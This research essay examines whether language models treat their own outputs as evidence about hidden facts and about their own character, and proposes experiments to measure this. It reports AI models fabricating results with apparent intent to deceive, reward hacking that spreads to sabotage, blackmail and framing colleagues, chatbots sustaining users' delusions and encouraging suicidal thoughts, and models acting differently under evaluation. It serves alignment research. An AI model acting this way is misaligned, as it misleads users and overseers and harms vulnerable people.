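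The confound could explain the later of these claims but not the first, because there was no earlier false statement to mislead the model. People who report a program's output have usually run the program, so the model may infer from its own report that the program ran. Transluce suggested that the claims could also arise because the model's private reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in its context. When a user asks how it got a number, the model has only its public answer and has to guess the rest. Training that rewards convincing answers could also produce these claims if graders cannot tell whether the code ran.

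A model may also know that its claim is false. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller model, tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out a long algorithm exactly as written. They report that its reasoning often showed an intention to deceive. A model that knows it ran nothing is not self-deluded, even if it keeps defending the claim. Their result concerns a different model and a particular type of request, but it means that an invented result is weak evidence of a false belief unless someone can also read the model's reasoning.

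### A shopkeeper in a blazer

In the Project Vend experiment, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. On 31 March 2025, the agent said it had discussed restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another supplier and said it had signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

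Each of these claims fits the one before. Someone who had discussed restocking with a colleague and visited an office to sign a contract would have a body and could deliver a parcel. The model may have drawn this conclusion from claims it had made up. But most of what it had read about shopkeepers was about people, so it could have taken on a human role without treating any particular sentence as evidence. Parts of the set-up were also misleading, since Anthropic had told the model it was using email when its messages went through Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode.

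People's corrections did not end the delusion. The agent's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, which also never happened, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to confused employees and went back to running the shop. If its notes were guiding its beliefs, false notes could apparently end the delusion as well as sustain it.

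### Delusions in long conversations

Single episodes cannot show how common such persistence is. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is a statistical analysis of 390,447 messages from 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement raised the chance of later ones, both from the same speaker and from the other.

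In the model, every endorsement of a delusion adds to a running total, which shrinks by a fixed proportion each turn. The total, multiplied by a strength β, is added to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to halve.

| Influence | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
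| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply but had almost no effect a few turns later. The chatbot's own messages had a weaker effect that lasted much longer and built up. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the accumulated effect of the chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off delusions and chatbots keep them going. In this analysis, the chatbot's consistency with itself mattered more than sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which public discussion has mostly blamed.

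The confound would produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that conversations stay on one subject. If a user spends fifty turns on a theory of cosmic vibrations, most of the chatbot's replies may endorse it because each responds to the same theory, not because the previous reply endorsed it. A message's influence on the same speaker's later messages was similar in strength and half-life for users and chatbots, as one would expect if both were following a shared topic. The chatbots' total influence on their own later messages was larger mostly because they endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% for users.

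The labels may also exaggerate the persistence. The labelling model was given each message together with the three before it, so one clearly delusional message could affect the labels of the next three. For about a quarter of the chatbot messages it marked as delusional, most human raters disagreed. All 19 people had donated their conversations because something had gone badly wrong, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

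Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment on people as unethical, but a chatbot can be tested without a vulnerable user. Existing tests usually simulate a delusional user and score the chatbot's response. The researchers recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, and suggest doing this by replaying real conversations.

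## Whether rewarded behaviour becomes evidence about the model's character

The hidden fact behind a text can also be who is writing it. Suppose 5% of authors are rude people, whose lines are rude half the time, and only 1% of everyone else's lines are rude. A good predictor gives a rude first line a probability of 0.03. After one rude line, the probability that the author is one of the rude people is 0.72, so the probability that the next line is rude rises to 0.37. A base model makes the same update when it sampled the rude line itself.

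In September 2022, the writer Janus published *Simulators*, an influential account of models like GPT. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, Janus argued that these models are simulators, which can play any character in their training text and have no identity of their own. Janus distinguished them from the kinds of AI that earlier writers had expected: agents with their own goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea of simulators in 2023. On this view, as Asvin G. and Lindsey describe it, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and chat formatting triggers it.

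In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this view to predict the effects of training. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

Marks and colleagues also give an example of the same inference within a single reply. Someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. The model seems to have taken a few words in its own turn as evidence of what kind of AI was speaking. But those words also implied that it had a secret goal, so any fluent continuation had to name one.

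### A character or a settled policy

On the opposing view, reward turns the model into an agent with a settled policy, so one odd line is only noise. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this change a shift from simulation to enaction. Post-training may select the Assistant's outputs by their results rather than their likelihood, so the model may come to treat them as its own actions. Marks and colleagues also consider a stronger version, in which the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. Networks that learned chess from scratch show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to imitate.

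They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training that rewards keeping users engaged could teach the network to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, even though none of the characters wants to keep users engaged. The rewarded behaviour would then be evidence of the switching rule rather than of any character's personality.

The evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that promised the model either a task it likes or one it dislikes, depending on a coin flip. The model wrote "heads", which led to the task it likes, 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model completes the user's text. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting,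 it continued the text as part of a programming notebook's data file, much as a base model might.

### When past conduct is good evidence

Someone reading a model's transcripts is right to treat its behaviour as evidence of its policy, but how much one line should count depends on the prior. In the example above, a rude line multiplies the odds of a rude author by 0.5/0.01 = 50. For an assistant trained extensively to be polite, the prior probability of a rude disposition might be 1 in 10,000. One rude line would raise that to 0.5%, two in a row to 20% and three in a row to 93%. Each polite line would roughly halve the odds. An occasional rude line is therefore weak evidence of a rude disposition, and the base model's jump to 0.72 would be far too large for a trained assistant.

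A slip in the model's output should be even weaker evidence about its policy for the model than for an observer. A network with perfect access to its own policy would gain no information about it from a random sample. Real networks probably lack that access, so their earlier outputs may still be informative to them, as the written steps of a sum are.

It is also unclear whether an overreaction counts as a delusion. A model that expects to be rude also writes the next line, so its expectation affects the outcome, whereas its beliefs about the padlock have no effect on whether the padlock opens. If the model raises the probability of rudeness to 0.37 after a slip, it will be rude 37% of the time, and its forecast will be correct. The inference is then closer to a novelist's choice of a detective's name than to a false belief about who wrote a paper.

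For the same reason, training a model to predict its own samples cannot remove the overreaction. The cancellation proof requires the hidden fact to be independent of the model's choices, but a model's character consists of its choices. A model that jumps to 0.37 after a slip and one that stays at 0.01 would each predict their own records perfectly, so only a reward can favour one over the other. If every rude line lowers the reward, training favours returning to politeness after a slip, provided that slips occur in training and the scorer detects them.

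### From the context into the weights

There is a serious objection to the thesis that on-policy training removes the confound. Reinforcing an action also reinforces whatever character best explains it, so reinforcement learning may move the inference from the context into the weights.

A simplified model makes the mechanism exact. Suppose the network mixes several characters, where character θ has weight *w*_θ and gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability *p*_θ(*y* | *x*). The network's own probability for the answer is

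π(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_θ · *p*_θ(*y* | *x*).

Let each weight come from an adjustable score *z*_θ, with *w*_θ proportional to e^(*z*_θ). The policy gradient then changes the scores in proportion to the reward times

∂ log π(*y* | *x*) / ∂*z*_θ = P(θ | *x*, *y*) − *w*_θ.

The first term on the right is the posterior probability that character θ gave the answer. On-policy sampling does not remove this term, because it comes from the update rule, not the data.

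Suppose a model mixes an honest character with weight 0.99, which cheats on 1% of tests, and an unscrupulous one with weight 0.01, which cheats on half of them. After a cheat, the posterior probability of the unscrupulous character is 0.34, so rewarding the cheat raises that character's score by 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33 units. If the prompt instead allows cheating, and the honest character cheats half the time while the unscrupulous one cheats 60% of the time, the posterior is 0.012 and the increase is 0.002 units, about 165 times smaller. But permission also makes cheating 34 times as common at first, so the average increase per attempt is only about five times smaller.

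A network can also earn the reward by making the honest character more likely to cheat on tests, without changing the rest of that character. So if the objection is right, cheating may spread into other misconduct, but how far depends on which change is easier for the network to make.

### Cheating that spread

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on its production coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

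Outsiders have no access to those tasks or to Claude's weights, so two groups repeated the design with open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at the loopholes. In control runs, they closed the loopholes. They then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Eight measures came from an automated auditor that tried 101 scenarios, and two came from situations in which the model could gain by blackmailing someone or framing a colleague.

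Misconduct rose as the models began to cheat, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. The five runs that learned to cheat without a countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Training had not rewarded blackmail or false accusations, so something must have carried over from the cheating.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a weaker and less regular effect. They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at the UK AI Security Institute. Some prompts described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, so a model that cheated was also disobeying. All four models learned to cheat under these prompts, but the average rate of misconduct in the worst run was only 6.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed.

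In other runs, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead. The average misconduct rate reached 12.8% in one Olmo run, mostly because the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. However, the control for that model, trained with the loopholes closed, had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. In two of the four models, the documents raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning. Some of the spread may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating.

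### Giving permission in advance

If cheating spreads to other behaviour because of what it implies about the model's character, giving the model permission to cheat should reduce the spread. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. It adds an instruction requesting or excusing the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

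Jose and Stastny told Llama during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic's study reported a reduction of 75% to 90% from the same technique. In the UK replication by Golechha and colleagues, the prompt that asked for cheating produced the highest average misconduct, but one of the researchers agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

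Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested different prompt wordings while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 with supervised learning on code with hidden security flaws. This training normally makes the model express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Describing the model as malicious and evil in the prompt nearly eliminated this effect, as did stating that its code often contained subtle errors. A placebo prompt with almost the same wording as the latter, but no mention of errors, did not, so the instruction has to account for the behaviour.

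Giving a model permission for bad behaviour during training may hide some of the misalignment that spreads from it instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions also mentioned preparing material for a class. A model trained on secure code did not show this effect. The model trained on insecure code had apparently learned a bad character that appears only in a teaching context.

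The same study used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own earlier answers (on-policy) or those of another model, Qwen3-32B (off-policy). Training a model on exactly what it already writes would change almost nothing, so the researchers threw out every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". When they later used the inoculation prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after on-policy training and 21.6% after off-policy training. The on-policy model gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

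On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. More generally, the effect was larger when the model assigned the training text a lower probability. The mixture formula predicts this, because an answer that the usual character would often give barely changes the posterior. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without rewards for outcomes, so they test the effect of the training text's source, not the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole.

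Reasoning in the training text reduced the effect further. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on Qwen's plain answers. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% with the reasoning removed from the training text and 3.1% with it included. Qwen's reasoning often noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, which is an innocent motive for giving one. The fall to 6.3% without the reasoning suggests that something else about these answers, perhaps their format, also mattered.

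### Inference or shared features

The spread could also occur without any inference about character. If a network uses the same internal features to represent careless code, lies and villains, strengthening those features for one would strengthen them for the others. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4o that found such a feature. It became more active after training on misconduct, and researchers could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour by adjusting it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so it may represent a type of person. In that case, inference about character and shared features describe the same process at different levels.

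The success of permission may be weaker evidence for inference than it seems. Permission leaves the output the same and changes only its implications, but Tan and colleagues found that inoculation works just as well where there is nothing to excuse. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and told it in the prompt that it always speaks Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the network to change its behaviour everywhere, an explanation that does not need a judgement about anyone's character.

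Stronger evidence for inference comes from training on answers that point to a villain only when combined. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Liking Wagner is not villainous, so the model more likely combined small clues about who was speaking than relied on a general feature for misconduct.

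The same experiment also shows that the process can be crude. The researchers inoculated the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The persona nearly disappeared without the instruction and appeared almost every time with it. Several models also adopted the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A careful reasoner would not treat that prohibition as a cue to adopt one, so the wording it shares with the original instruction evidently matters as well as its meaning.

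Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's beliefs about cheating control how far cheating spreads to other misconduct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. After it learned to cheat, its misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The model's stated view of cheating did not determine what it learned from being rewarded for cheating.

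The documents could still create a new association. Another 19,000 or so described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents and then taught to cheat appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The model could have inferred what type of agent it was from its conduct, but a learned association between two features would produce the same result. Jose and Stastny conclude that their documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested only one model, and training on more documents might change the result.

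### Drift over a conversation

Character can also shift without any further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as the models played 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost. Subtracting the average activity across all roles from the default Assistant's activity gives a direction in each model's internal activity, and a reply's position along it measures how Assistant-like the model is at that point. Much the same direction exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

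Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers also assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. First replies that were further from the Assistant tended to precede more harmful answers (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But the role instruction was still in the context, so the first reply need not have caused the second.

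Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. This differs from what we would expect if a model learned its character from its own replies, since each departure from its usual character should then make the next more likely. In the study of delusional conversations, by contrast, a chatbot's own messages had the longest-lasting influence.

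The figures do not rule out an influence from the model's own replies. In a conversation on one subject, successive messages resemble each other, so the latest message would predict little of the change between replies even if earlier replies mattered. The analysis also did not use the model's previous position as a predictor, and each user message was partly a response to the model's previous reply.

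Lu and colleagues limited the drift by setting a minimum value for the model's activity along the Assistant direction. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama had drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and setting the minimum prevented this. The method acts directly on the model's internal state, so it would help whether the user's messages or the model's own caused the drift.

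## How residual delusion could be tested

To find out whether a model still treats its own guesses as evidence, an experimenter has to measure how much its belief about θ changes when it makes a guess without any information. Let *b*(θ) be the model's belief before the guess and *b*ₐ(θ) its belief after guessing *a*. In log-odds, the residual delusion is

D(*a*) = log [*b*ₐ(*a*) / (1 − *b*ₐ(*a*))] − log [*b*(*a*) / (1 − *b*(*a*))].

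A model without the confound has D(*a*) = 0 for every possible guess, and its beliefs about the other values of θ don't change either. In the example with twenty possible authors, a model whose probability for Maxwell rises from 5% to 95% after it writes "Maxwell" has D = log 361, or about 5.9. A model that had lost half of the confound, as measured by D, would end at 50%.

### Beliefs that are right only on average

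Statisticians often use a weaker test, which requires only that beliefs stay the same on average. If π(*a*) is the probability of guessing *a*, the condition is

Σ π(*a*) · *b*ₐ(θ) = *b*(θ).

This is called the martingale property, after the statistical term for a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. In the prize-or-frog game, a deluded model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1 after picking box 1, and probability 0 after picking box 2. It picks each box half the time, so these probabilities average to the correct value of 1/2, and the model passes the test even though it is badly wrong after every pick.

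The same is true of any ideal predictor with the confound. At temperature 1, it writes each name as often as it predicts an informed author would, so by the rules of probability, its average belief after writing a name must equal its belief beforehand. Failing a martingale test is still informative. A model that doesn't treat its guesses as evidence keeps the same belief after every guess, so its average belief doesn't change either. If the average changes when the model has received no new information, something is wrong, though the confound may not be the cause.

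### Martingale tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies the martingale test to data whose order carries no information, such as clinical trial results. Suppose a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest one at a time. Averaged over many runs, the forecast for patient 100 should equal the forecast for patient 51, because the generated results add no new data. The paper calls a change in this average an introspective hallucination.

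The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. Given 50 zeros and ones, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100 more. With random numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed. The researchers point out that small errors accumulate over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the rule at each step, it will depart at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs.

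These failures don't measure the confound, because the standard of comparison was a Bayesian model that learns from each patient it invents as if the patient were real. Learning this way is reasonable when the aim is to imagine a whole trial whose results fit together, but it also produces the delusion in the prize-or-frog game. A model that ignored its invented patients would pass the same checks on averages, but its results would vary less between runs. After 50 observations, the average of 25 invented outcomes varies about 1.2 times as much if the model learns from them, and the average of 100 varies about 1.7 times as much. Falck and colleagues examined this variation in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. As the number of observations grew, it shrank more slowly than it should, whether or not a model learns from its invented patients.

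He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test into a measure of reasoning. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model rated how strongly the text favoured a claim at each step, and its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes in belief:

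Δ*b* = M · *b* + constant + error,

where *b* is the earlier belief and the slope M is the Martingale Score. A rational reasoner's score is zero, because nobody could predict the direction of its next update from what it already believes. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.10 per step for contested opinions, so two claims that started 40 points apart would be 44 points apart one step later. On questions with known answers, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

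Whether the confound raises this score depends on the temperature. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and a model with the confound starts with a 70% belief that the answer is "yes". At temperature zero it always writes "yes", and its belief rises to 98%. If it starts at 30%, it writes "no" and its belief falls to 2%. Across these two cases M is 1.4. At temperature 1, the model that starts at 70% writes "yes" 68% of the time and ends at 98%, and otherwise writes "no" and ends at 11%. Its average final belief is 70%, the same as its starting belief, so M is zero, even though the model treats its own answer as equally strong evidence at both temperatures.

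A positive score can also arise because a model looks only for arguments that support its starting view, or because the judge mistakes a longer argument for a more confident one. Random errors in the judge's first rating are a less likely cause, because when that rating is too high by chance, the next one tends to be lower, which pushes M below zero.

He and colleagues did not systematically study reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, but they included DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, which share a base model. When the models reasoned step by step, R1, which was trained to reason at length, scored lower than V3 in eight of nine comparisons, but its score was positive in all nine. Reasoning training may therefore reduce this kind of entrenchment without ending it, though the two models also differ in other ways.

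### A guess that cannot carry knowledge

Questions about real facts make D hard to interpret, because a model that names a paper's author may partly remember the paper, which could justify some increase in its confidence. To rule this out, a program can write catalogues for invented museums, list twenty possible curators for each and choose one at random. It stores the choice in a record that the model can't see, so the model's guess has no connection with the right answer.

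The prompt should say that the museum opened last week, so that a member of staff would know the curator's name but the model could not have learned it in training. The catalogue still has to be about something that people could know. If the prompt said that a lottery would pick the curator tomorrow, nobody could know the name yet, and even a model with the confound would have no reason to treat its guess as evidence.

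The experimenter then presents the same name in four ways and measures the change in belief each time.

| Source of the name | Correct change in belief | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The model samples it as its guess | None | Measures D |
| The experimenter inserts it in the model's turn | None | Covers names that the model would rarely choose |
| A user who works at the museum states it | Large | Checks that the model responds to evidence |
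| A die selects it, and the prompt says so | None | Measures the effect of seeing the name at all |

When the guess is a single word, the model performs the same calculation whether it sampled the word or an experimenter inserted it. The experimenter can therefore find the average result for sampled guesses without sampling any, by inserting each of the twenty names and weighting the results by the model's probabilities for those names. The two conditions differ when the model reasons before guessing, because the sampled text then includes the reasoning.

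Models can sometimes detect inserted text, but an inserted name should not look out of place if it is one of twenty equally plausible names. The system prompt should stay the same throughout, because a change of persona could affect the result. When Asvin G. and Lindsey varied the personas in which Llama wrote and read text, its entropy was lowest when the two matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant.

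Suppose the model's own guess raises its belief in Maxwell from 5% to 15%, the die raises it to 6% and the member of staff raises it to 95%. In log-odds, these changes are 1.21, 0.19 and 5.89. Subtracting the effect of the die leaves 1.02 for the guess and 5.70 for the member of staff, so the model gives its own guess about 18% of the weight it gives an informed person. A D of zero would be uninformative if the member of staff also had no effect, because the model would be ignoring the conversation altogether.

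The follow-up question should make the model use the name rather than repeat it, because a model can repeat a name without believing it. The prompt can give each curator an office number and ask where to deliver a parcel. Copying "Maxwell" wouldn't produce "office 14", Maxwell's office, but a tendency to be consistent would, since someone who has just named Maxwell would normally send the parcel there.

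### Statements, bets and probes

Suppose a correct delivery earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model can look up the curator first for a fee. If it believes its guess with probability 5%, looking is worth up to 0.95. If it believes the guess with probability 95%, looking is worth at most 0.05. The highest fee it will pay therefore reveals its belief. Checking a guess doesn't contradict it, so a model that keeps its guess only to sound consistent can still pay. Models that learned from informed experts may look things up too rarely in general, but that habit should affect the guess and the die equally.

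The experimenter can also ask the model for a probability, or train a probe to read its belief from its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, show why these measures may disagree. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be, and a further calculation inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. If V(*a*) is the value of the position that move *a* leads to, the belief-action gap is

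R = max E[V(*a*′)] − E[V(*a*)].

Here E averages over the estimated belief, and the maximum is over all available moves *a*′. The gap is zero when the model makes the best move under that estimated belief.

Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.27, but it also made the model's position harder to decode. The probe identified the exact cell in 35% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13% afterwards. In the museum test, a probe might therefore show a weaker belief in Maxwell after reasoning only because the belief had become harder to decode.

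Direct questions are also an imperfect test, because a model's answers don't always match its actions. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They also recorded 682 points at which the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning, but the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed at only 14 of them.

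More capable models show a similar mismatch. During a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

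In the museum test, the payoffs are known, so the experimenter can calculate the gap without inferring what the model values. A model that reports 5% for Maxwell but declines a lookup that would reduce its payoff by 0.1 has an expected payoff of 0.05 instead of 0.90, a gap of 0.85. Its stated probability is correct, but it acts as if the guess were reliable. That could be a delusion that the stated probability doesn't reveal, or a habit of not checking. The die condition helps distinguish the two, because a general habit would appear there too.

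A probe needs the same control, since it may detect only that the name is in the text. Even a probe that passes this control doesn't show that the model uses the belief. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the model's internal activity how firmly it had settled on a move, yet pushing that activity towards a chosen move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed the preferred move in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

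The experimenter should first measure the belief *b*(θ) before the reasoning begins, then track it through the reasoning to see when it changes. In the grid, the model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model later announced a decision in words, it typically did so 523 tokens after the preference had settled. A measurement taken just before a reasoning model writes "Maxwell" could therefore already include the effect of the guess.

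### How many museums

The number of museums needed depends on how much D varies between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of D after subtracting the effect of the die, and let δ be the smallest average effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ².

If σ is 1, the experimenter needs 17 museums to detect a guess that doubles the odds and 237 to detect one that raises the odds by a fifth. Each museum counts once, even if the experimenter inserts all twenty names, because results from the same catalogue are not independent.

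To conclude that the confound is gone, the experimenter would need more than a non-significant result. They should choose a limit in advance, such as a change in odds of less than a fifth in either direction, and show that the average effect lies within it. If the true effect is zero and σ is 1, a test with 258 museums has an 80% chance of showing this.

These figures assume access to the model's token probabilities. If the experimenter can only count answers, a 20% increase in the odds of a name raises its frequency from 5% to 5.9%, and detecting that takes about 9,200 answers in each condition. For models available only through an interface that doesn't return probabilities, lookup fees would be a more practical measure.

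### Installing the confound and removing it

The museum test measures how much of the confound a finished model has, but it doesn't identify which part of training reduced it. Comparing released models doesn't settle this because they differ in too many ways, and neither does comparing the OLMo-3 checkpoints, because their training stages came in a fixed order. Douglas and colleagues call for research on how RLHF and DPO affect predictor-policy incoherence, independently of the reward model. Answering the same question about delusions requires a controlled experiment in which researchers deliberately give a model the confound and compare ways of removing it.

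The padlock game is a good starting point because the model can learn some digits of the code and can only guess the others. A text version could give a hint after each flip about whether the switch is now right, with one hint in four wrong. Experts who know the code supply the transcripts for SFT. From these, the model should learn that any switch a player has just flipped is right, and so expect a favourable hint 75% of the time. When the model itself flips a switch whose digit it can only guess, the correct forecast is 50%. If, after SFT, the model doesn't forecast about 75% for these switches, SFT has not installed the confound and there is nothing for on-policy RL to remove.

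Copies of the model then receive equal amounts of one of four kinds of training:

- reinforcement learning on the model's own games, with a reward for opening the lock
- the same reinforcement learning, plus a loss for predicting the hints
- training to predict the hints in games by another player who doesn't know the code
- more SFT on the experts' transcripts.

The theory predicts that reward and the prediction loss together will correct both the model's moves and its forecasts of the hints, while more SFT will correct neither. Reward alone should improve the moves, and training on the other player's games should correct the forecasts. The other player needs to be competent enough to reach the kinds of positions the model reaches. Otherwise, on-policy data could appear to help only because the other player's games don't cover those positions.

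The learnable digits serve as a control. When the model flips one of those switches to the value it has learned, a forecast of 75% is still correct. If training lowers that forecast too, the model has become less confident about everything rather than learning to discount its guesses. This comparison also preserves the model's real self-knowledge, which a crude penalty for confidence would destroy.

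Researchers should then test each model on games with the same structure but a different story, such as a doctor searching for the cause of an illness, and on the museum catalogues, where training gave no reward. They should also lengthen the games, for example from 40 flips to 200, and insert unrelated text between a guess and the question about it. The full history has to stay in the context, because if evidence is deleted, the model can be right to trust its own notes about it.

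The experiment should treat each training run, rather than each game, as one sample, because even a million games from one network provide little evidence of how the method would affect another. Researchers can reduce noise by starting all four kinds of training from the same SFT model, then repeating the whole procedure with a new SFT model. Ten repetitions, or 40 training runs after SFT, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods if the average difference is as large as its standard deviation across repetitions. Using small models would make this affordable.

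| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Reward alone improves the moves but not the forecasts | Reinforcement learning corrects what the model does, not what it believes |
| Reward alone improves both, including in new games | Learning to act well also corrects beliefs, which the theory does not guarantee |
| The other player's games correct forecasts as well as the model's own do | The correction comes from records in which nobody knew θ, and the model need not write them |
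| Forecasts improve only with the model's own games, although the other player reached the same positions | Training on its own samples has an effect that the cancellation argument leaves out |
| More SFT on experts works as well as the other methods | The improvement comes from extra training, or the confound was not stable |
| Forecasts improve in the padlock game but D stays high for the museums | The model has learned a rule for one game |
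| D falls for short contexts but not for long ones | The correction depends on histories like those in training |

### Keeping the purpose hidden

A model that realises it is taking a test of overconfidence could look up every curator and appear to have no delusion, whatever it does in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

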